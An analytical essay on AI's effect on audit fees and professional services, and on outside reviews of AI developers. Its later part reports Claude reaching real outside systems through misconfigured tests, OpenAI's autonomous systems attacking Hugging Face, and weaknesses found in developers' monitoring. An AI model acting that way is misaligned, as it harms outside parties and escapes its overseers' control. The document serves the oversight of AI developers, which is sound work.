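KPMG still bought the audit. With thousands of auditors and plenty of AI tools, it could have checked its own books very well, but it couldn't have given itself an outside opinion. UK law probably required the audit, so the case doesn't show whether KPMG would have paid for one voluntarily.

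### How far the fee can fall

Suppose an audit costs 100, of which 70 pays for labour and 30 covers liability, final review, technology and profit. The fee can fall to 65 if AI halves the labour cost and to 37 if AI cuts it by 90%, but it would still be 30 if labour were free.

Auditors charge more for risky clients. *Asymmetric Audit Fee Adjustment under Uncertainty* (2026) used 4,090 yearly records of US listed companies and found that fees rose by about 1.06% for each one-point rise in a commercial risk score. Some of that increase may pay for extra testing, and the rest may compensate the auditor for the risk of a lawsuit.

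AI adds costs of its own. EY's $1 billion investment in technology and staff would come to $6,250 per audit if spread over the 160,000 audits on its platform. That is less than 0.1% of the median S&P 500 company's audit fee, which FERF puts at $7.96 million, but almost a third of a $20,000 fee.

The example also shows why outsiders can't work out from KPMG's discount how much AI saved. A 14% discount would pass on the whole saving if AI had cut Grant Thornton's labour by a fifth, but only 40% of the saving if AI had halved it. If AI had saved nothing, Grant Thornton could have paid for the discount out of its profit. Its time records might show how much labour AI saved, but they aren't public.

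### Who keeps the saving

When an auditor's costs fall, the client's share of the saving depends mainly on whether it could switch to another auditor. Suppose an auditor's annual costs, including a normal profit, have fallen from 100 to 65, and a rival has the same costs. In the first year, the rival would spend an extra 10 learning the client's books, and the client would spend 5 helping it. Over five years, these switching costs average 3 a year, so the client gains by leaving if its present auditor charges more than 68. The client should therefore get most of the saving if rivals are willing to bid, but if none are, the auditor can keep charging 100.

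Large companies have few audit firms to choose from. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) earned 98% of the audit fees paid by the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London market, in 2024, according to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025). Only 29 of those companies changed auditor that year. Independence rules may also exclude a firm that already advises the company. KPMG had a similar problem in choosing its own auditor, since it would be unlikely to want Deloitte, EY or PwC to see its accounts.

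Audit fees have kept rising so far. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) puts US audit fees at a record $18.7 billion for the 2025 financial year, although the number of companies reporting them fell to 6,674, the lowest in 20 years. Average total fees per company, which include some other services, rose 7% to $3.36 million. Small companies dropping out would raise the average even at constant prices, but it would not raise the total. Fees might have risen faster without AI, so audit firms may be passing on some of their savings from it, but there is no sign yet that clients as a group are paying less.

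Audit firms have cut junior jobs. In the UK, KPMG reduced its graduate intake from 1,399 to 942, and the other three Big Four firms made cuts of 6–18%, according to City AM's *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes on entry level work*. Fortune (2025) reported that PwC also planned to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by almost a third over three years. If fees hold steady while wage costs fall, the partners who own the firms should benefit. Average pay for PwC's UK partners rose slightly to £865,000 in a year of job cuts, according to Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions*. But PwC's UK chief mainly blamed the country's weak productivity for the smaller graduate intake, so AI may explain only part of the cuts.

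Partners' jobs are also at risk. In April 2026 KPMG said it would cut 10% of its US audit partners, although its audit business was growing, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Cut 10% of US Audit Partners to Reshape Practice* (2026). KPMG already had more partners than its competitors, which could explain the cut without AI. But it expects to need fewer people. Its audit technology chief, Thomas Mackenzie, predicts that "next to no human beings" will do routine testing there within two to three years, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026).

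More clients may now ask for a discount. The OnlyCFO newsletter's *AI is Coming for Audit Fees* advises finance chiefs to press their auditors as KPMG did. This will probably work best for companies that have simple books and several firms competing for their business. The median smaller US listed company pays $270,231 for its audit, according to Ideagen's *Smaller reporting company, smaller audit bill*. KPMG International's fee isn't far above that, so its discount is a better guide for those companies than for a global bank.

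### Three questions about a service

Other professional services also combine labour with someone's willingness to take responsibility for the result. Three things make customers more likely to keep buying such a service from an established firm: an outsider relies on the result, the buyer can't check it directly, and a mistake would be expensive and come to light late.

| Service | Does an outsider rely on it? | Can the buyer check it? | Costly mistakes that surface late? | What buyers will probably keep paying a firm for |
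|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Yes | No | Yes | The signed opinion |
| Credit rating | Yes | No | Yes | A rating that many investors accept |
| Formal legal opinion | Often | Partly | Yes | The signed opinion |
| SOC 2 report | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | The signature, at a low price |
| Penetration test | Sometimes | Reported flaws only | Often | Difficult systems and tests that customers demand |
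| Contract review | Rarely | Mostly | In large deals | Large or unusual contracts |
| Tax return | Rarely | If it is simple | If it is complex | Complex or disputed returns |
| Management consulting | Rarely | Seldom | Sometimes | Decisions that a manager has to defend |

The answers for credit ratings, legal opinions, contract review and tax returns are reasoned guesses. Recent evidence shows what buyers did about audits, SOC 2 reports, security work and consulting, but it is uneven.

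### Audits, ratings and legal opinions

In FERF's survey, 67% of respondents weren't considering a new auditor, and 51% had kept the same one for more than a decade. Large companies would also save little by switching. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue spend about 0.057% of it on the audit, so halving the fee would save them less than 0.03% of revenue. A finance chief who hired an unknown firm for that saving would have trouble justifying the choice if the accounts later had to be corrected.

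Large firms may also do better work. In the UK regulator's 2026 review, fewer than half of the inspected audits by firms outside the largest six had a positive outcome, according to CPIA. These were audits of public-interest entities, such as listed companies, banks and insurers.

Even so, firms outside the Big Four increased their share of these audits from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, according to the FRC. The Big Four still earned 91% of the fees, so the other firms must have gained mostly smaller clients. Some of those clients may have switched because the Big Four no longer wanted their business. *Big Four's AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) describes the Big Four's deliberate retreat from AIM, London's market for smaller companies.

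Credit ratings are like audits in that investors can't check them when they buy a bond, and a wrong rating may not cause a loss for years. A bank making a single large loan could have an AI model analyse the borrower instead of using a rating. But a company selling bonds to 500 investors would probably still buy a rating, because otherwise each investor would have to pay for a separate analysis, and some would have rules that require a rating.

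A formal legal opinion is a signed letter in which a law firm states, for example, that a loan agreement is enforceable. A lender often asks the borrower's lawyers for one. AI can do much of the research, and the lender's own lawyers can check the reasoning. But the lender may discover a mistake only when the borrower stops paying, so it will want the letter to come from an insured firm.

### SOC 2 reports and the price of a signature

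SOC 2 reports also have outside readers, but customers can ask to see some of the evidence behind them. After the Delve scandal, LiteLLM and Context AI still wanted an outside auditor's signature.

Investors expect this demand to continue. *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance* (Dina, 2026) reports that Comp AI, which sells security-compliance software that uses AI agents, raised $34 million in September. The investment is better evidence of investors' hopes than of what customers will accept instead of a SOC 2 report.

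If labour gets much cheaper, an honest SOC 2 report should get cheaper too. But the fee still has to cover a reviewer and insurance against mistakes. A buyer who is offered a very cheap report should ask how the firm pays for both.

### Work the buyer can check

Companies have fewer reasons to pay an established firm for work they can check themselves. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, listed companies in the United States have to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and they often hire accountants or consultants to help. The start-up Petual says more than 50 public companies now use its AI software for this work (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools*). That is less than 1% of the companies that report audit fees in the United States. These companies can compare the software's results with their own records, but the larger ones still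 need an outside auditor's opinion on the controls.

AI should also take over much routine contract review. If it reports that a supplier can raise its prices every month, the buyer can check by reading the clause. It's harder for the buyer to tell whether the AI missed another clause. The risk from a missed clause is small in a contract for office plants but serious in the purchase of a company.

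Tax returns also vary in how easily the buyer can check them. An employee with one salary can check a return against the employer's figures. A group with subsidiaries in five countries may not learn for years that the tax authority disagrees with its return, and by then it may owe penalties. The authority doesn't rely on the adviser's signature the way a lender relies on an auditor's, so the group is mainly paying for judgment and help in a dispute.

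The buyer of a penetration test can reproduce any flaw the tester reports, so an AI tester can be useful without a famous name. A report of no flaws is much harder to trust, and customers who ask a supplier for a test may want to know who did it. LiteLLM chose an established firm, Trail of Bits, after it was attacked a second time.

AI can also increase demand for established firms by creating new dangers. In April, Anthropic launched Mythos, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The consulting company Accenture has since had more than 1,000 inquiries from clients worried about their defences, Foley reported in the Financial Times, even though investors fear that AI could destroy Accenture's business. These clients turned to a firm they already knew, though their inquiries may not lead to sales.

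### Consulting, and hiring a known firm as cover

Management consultants usually advise the client alone, so no bank or customer insists on their signature. Their fees are under more visible pressure than auditors' fees. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (August 2026) reported that companies were demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four. PwC plans to standardise its consulting services worldwide after a fall in consulting fees, according to City AM's *PwC consulting overhaul reveals AI reckoning for the Big Four*. Only 49% of clients think consulting projects are worth more than they cost, according to a research firm quoted in City AM's *Cuts, struggles and breakups*.

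Yet a manager may hire an expensive consultant for personal cover, or protection from blame. Suppose a famous firm charges $500,000 for advice on closing a factory, and a newcomer using AI charges $100,000. Each firm's advice has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If it is, the manager has a 10% chance of losing their job after hiring the famous firm and a 50% chance after hiring the newcomer. Hiring the famous firm costs the company $400,000 more but cuts the manager's overall risk of losing their job from 5% to 1%.

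Cover can be worth the money for the company. Its directors often can't judge the advice, and they may reasonably worry that a manager will pick an obscure adviser who says what the manager wants to hear. Requiring a well-known firm makes that harder, though famous firms also like to please clients. MY-CPE, a training provider for accountants, quotes the chief executive of the advisory firm Kroll, who thinks clients ultimately ask an adviser, "are you prepared to stand behind it?" But most consultants don't promise to repay the client's losses if a plan fails, so standing behind the advice may mean little more than defending it in a meeting.

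Government officials have particular reason to want protection from blame because they may have to explain a failure to parliament. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Big Four scoop £1.5bn in government contracts despite Labour's pledge* that by mid-October the Big Four had won more than £1.5 billion in UK public contracts in 2026, up from the year before, despite a government promise to cut spending. The total doesn't show how much of the money was for advice, or why officials chose these firms. But it does suggest that large buyers can complain about the cost of established firms and keep hiring them.

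Hiring a famous firm protects a manager less if the firm's own work becomes embarrassing. In June, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that most of the sources cited in a KPMG report about AI were fabricated, misattributed or impossible to verify (Miller, 2026, *KPMG's AI Report*). GPTZero has an interest in publicising such problems. After this case and Deloitte's invented citations in Australia, a manager's critics can ask why nobody checked the famous firm's work.

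AI may also change which choices managers have to defend. Once most companies use it for market research, a manager who pays a firm $500,000 for the same research will have to justify the expense. An outside firm's approval will probably protect managers from blame longest for rare and controversial decisions, such as closing a factory, where they can't point to a common practice.

James O'Dowd, who advises investors in professional services, argues in a Bloomberg Law opinion piece that clients buy exceptional partners rather than the firms behind them. If he is right, a respected partner could leave, use AI for the routine work and take many clients along. This seems plausible for advice, where the client knows the adviser personally, but less so for an audit, because most lenders and investors have never met the partner. They recognise the firm's name and care more about its insurance than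 about the partner's personal appeal.

### New audit firms built on AI

Some start-ups have stopped trying to sell software to auditors and become audit firms. Benford, based in Oslo and London, is a registered audit firm in Norway and has raised €5 million. Its qualified auditors manage each audit, handle the exceptions and sign the opinions, according to *Benford raises €5M to build a tech-native audit firm* (Dina, 2026). Repodo, an authorised audit firm founded by former executives of a Danish digital bank, has raised €8.2 million to do something similar in Denmark and later elsewhere in Europe, according to *Former Lunar Execs To Launch AI-enabled Audit Firm Repodo* (Faridi, 2026).

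These firms can meet the legal requirement for a licensed signature without a famous name. Benford is aiming at small and medium-sized companies, which it says large audit firms are abandoning. That is a sensible place to start, since many such companies need an audit only because the law requires one. If few outsiders read the accounts, a lower price may matter more than the auditor's reputation.

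Benford's system logs the source of every piece of evidence and assigns it to a particular auditor, which should make the work easier to inspect. It also saves time by carrying work over from one year to the next, but the UK regulator's latest review found that some auditors already rely too much on the previous year's work, according to CPIA. If a company changes how it sells its software, last year's tests may no longer be right.

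One of Benford's founders complains that in audit "the customer experience has got worse every year". Better software could spare clients a lot of tedious requests, but a bank that relies on the accounts doesn't need the audit to be pleasant for the client. An easy process also doesn't show that the work is reliable, since Delve's customers had a very easy time until the reports leaked.

A newcomer's price advantage may not last, because established firms can buy much the same AI, as KPMG has done through a partnership with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Suppose a newcomer cuts the labour cost in the earlier example from 70 to 7, but its other costs are 45 instead of 30 because its insurance is expensive and its technology costs are spread over few clients. It can charge 52, while an established firm that has only halved its labour cost must charge 65. If the established firm later cuts its labour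 cost by 90% too, it can charge 37.

The established firm might still choose not to match the newcomer's price. Suppose it has 100 clients paying 100 each, its cost per client has fallen to 37, and the newcomer would take ten of those clients by charging 52. If the established firm keeps its price, it earns 63 above cost from each of the other 90, or 5,670. If it cuts everyone's fee to 52, it keeps all 100 clients but earns only 1,500. It would do better to let the ten go, unless the remaining clients start asking for the same price.

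Other start-ups are helping existing firms or buying them. Clark, which has raised $11 million, sells AI "employees" that join an accounting firm's audit team (Bramwell, 2026, *Clark Launches Clerks*). A small firm can then cut its costs without giving up its name or its clients. Numica has raised $21 million in equity and debt to buy small American accounting firms from retiring owners and run them on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Numica raises $21M to buy accounting firms from retiring US owners*). With each firm, Numica gets a local reputation that would take a newcomer years to build, but clients who trusted the old owner may not trust Numica.

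In the next few years, newcomers will probably win some small clients, while established firms keep most of the large ones and use AI to lower their own costs. The shift-planning company could be among the first to switch, if its bank accepts the new auditor. The bank would have good reason to ask who owns the new firm, how much insurance it carries and how many audits each partner signs, and it should ask the company's current auditor the same questions.

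## Outside reviews of AI developers

Companies that build AI are the best placed to check themselves with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they can let those models read any internal record. Both companies invited outside reviewers in the autumn of 2026, though they would have had the least reason to do so if people only wanted capable checking from an audit.

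### How developers check their own models

Developers increasingly have one AI model read the records of what other models did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes automated monitors that review internal use of the company's models.

Anthropic also disclosed that, for eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and chatted with them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse. People could hardly have read all 133 million exchanges, but reading the flagged transcripts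 couldn't reveal any dangerous conversations the model had missed.

An AI agent searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems because a misconfigured test had connected it to the internet. The search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found it in August, in another set of transcripts, while they were assembling material for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Preparing for an outside review had exposed the mistake before METR read any of the material. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed some, and found nothing else as serious.

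Anthropic also had a Claude model, Mythos 5, review a draft of the risk report. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. It began by disclosing that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It described the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as candid and largely faithful. But it wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't expand the report to address them.

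That is more openness than the shift-planning company would need to show its customers. But readers have only Anthropic's word that this was the first review Claude wrote and that Claude saw everything relevant.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this isn't enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

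Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that METR staff were getting "employee-like access" and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six staff use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

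Anthropic's stated reason for outside review would apply to almost any audit. The company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. An outside reviewer can read that information and tell the public what it implies.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements that the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower:

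| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
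| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits essential.

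Transluce accepted a tighter restriction. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also plans to list which access requests OpenAI approved and declined, and it states that its access isn't "employee-like".

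Critics said the terms fell short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper.

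Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but broke Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That comparison seems right, since Goodfire's main readers work for the company it is assessing. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to attestation.

### What METR's reviews added

Anthropic concluded in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It reasoned mainly that its models probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed, that they were probably well aligned, and that its safeguards would probably catch what went wrong.

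METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the alignment training and safeguards. The reviewers considered Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

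The different reasoning matters more than the shared conclusion that the risk is low. Good safeguards might keep the risk low when Anthropic builds a stronger model, but if the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, the conclusion will stop being true as they improve.

The nonprofit METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were gaining capability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

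METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers were unlikely to infer a figure so close to two from it, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

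In May, METR (2026) found that the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic agreed to revise it. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

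The October review of misalignment had weaker terms than the new agreement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let the review be published without redactions. METR had much better access for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A reviewer with better access sees more secrets, so more of its evidence may be withheld from readers.

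### Why capability wasn't enough

Anthropic still wanted METR after Claude had reviewed the risk report, so it evidently didn't regard a capable AI reviewer as a substitute.

The companies may have invited outsiders mainly for political reasons. Public fear of AI had grown after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI companies had also pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But even a company that only wanted to calm the public would need an outsider, since a review by its own model would reassure few people. Paying customers may care less, since Anthropic and OpenAI sold plenty of AI before these agreements. The case therefore shows that some audiences want an outsider's judgment, but not that customers would pay for it.

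The outsiders also did useful checking. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses. METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in the same way in March. Both developers could have used their best models to look for these weaknesses, and perhaps they did, but people who hadn't built the systems still found new ones.

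### How the reviews compare with a certified audit

| | Audit of a US-listed company | Reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A committee of the company's directors chooses the auditor | The developer chooses, and OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Payment | The company pays a fee | METR took no fee for its November assessment, nor will Transluce for its pilot |
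| Standards | PCAOB standards | No common standard for the tests or the conclusions |
| Licence | A registered accounting firm must sign | Nobody needs one |
| Liability | Some investors can sue the auditor | Readers have no comparable right |
| Publication | The company must publish the opinion with its accounts | The evaluator publishes, but the developer can require or request redactions |

The reviewers are more financially independent than auditors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and doesn't depend on a fee from the company it reviews, so it avoids the usual conflict of interest. But it couldn't do this work unless developers cooperated and gave it access, and a developer that disliked a report could decline the next review.

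Free use of a developer's models can also slightly compromise a review. Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Sharing a model with the company under review would lower METR's grade on the independence scale proposed by Ghanem and Al-Bander.

The standards so far cover evaluators' working conditions. Transluce will describe its terms using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, so that readers can compare access and restrictions across reviews. Two evaluators could both follow AEF-1 and still disagree about how much evidence makes a risk "low".

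Transluce's published terms cover access, pay, staffing, disputes and publication, but not who would compensate anyone for a mistaken conclusion. It is hard to see how they could cover this. A lender can calculate what it lost by relying on false accounts, but a nonprofit could not pay for a catastrophe it had judged unlikely.

### Whether to call them audits

METR's reviews fit the definition of attestation well. Anthropic makes a claim about its own models, METR examines the claim, and the public and the government can act on METR's conclusion without having commissioned the review. METR has also shown that it is willing to publish criticism, which the firms that signed the leaked Delve reports have not.

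Brinsa's objection to the redactions, that the public got the verdict without the evidence, isn't strong either, because it applies to every clean audit opinion. A bank that reads audited accounts never sees the auditor's workpapers. The important difference is that PCAOB inspectors can open those workpapers, while no regulator routinely inspects METR's. If Anthropic's redactions hid a weak argument, readers would have to trust METR to notice and disclose it.

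Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Anthropic could send METR's reviewers home, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

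The complaint about staffing has some merit. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. At an assumed $300 an hour, the median audit fee for an S&P 500 company would pay for about 26,500 hours. METR was answering narrower questions, so it didn't need as many hours, but it could hardly have examined the whole company in that time.

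For now, "independent review" seems to describe METR's work better than "audit". Readers who know audits from company accounts would assume that somebody had set the standard, licensed the reviewer and could inspect the files. Using one label for both reviews would also hide that the October review was much lighter than the November one. For the October review, METR read one internal report, while the November review drew on about fifteen interviews and a large amount of internal data.

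### Accountants and consultants as evaluators

Professional-services firms have begun to enter this market. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, hence the $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

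Accenture began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, but it isn't an accounting firm. If it were Anthropic's auditor, the US ban on business partnerships with audit clients would probably rule out this arrangement. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so it has an interest in reassuring them about it. Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in Anthropic and don't depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets them will depend on how much of its evaluation income comes from Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund such work.

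Accountants themselves have made less progress. Nobody has asked the profession, according to the title of the Accounting Today piece on AI oversight. The SOC 2 report is probably their best way to get involved, because the AICPA's proposed criteria on AI governance and model monitoring would let an accounting firm examine a developer's controls in those areas.

Ordinary audit work could help with systems like Anthropic's contractor platforms. An auditor can check that a filter ran on all the traffic it should have covered without knowing how a model works internally. But Anthropic hadn't counted those platforms as a risk in its February report, so an auditor who tested only the systems on the company's list would have missed them too. A good accountant might have compared that list with the company's payments, which would include payments to the vendors that supply thousands of contractors.

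Judging whether a model is misaligned is a different skill from financial auditing, and accounting firms would have to hire people for it or work with a group like METR. The firms would bring licences, insurance and a regulator used to inspecting auditors' files. They would also have a conflict of interest, because they increasingly use the developers' models in their own audits. KPMG, for example, has a partnership with Anthropic, so if it reported that Claude was unreliable, its audit clients would want to know why it was using Claude.
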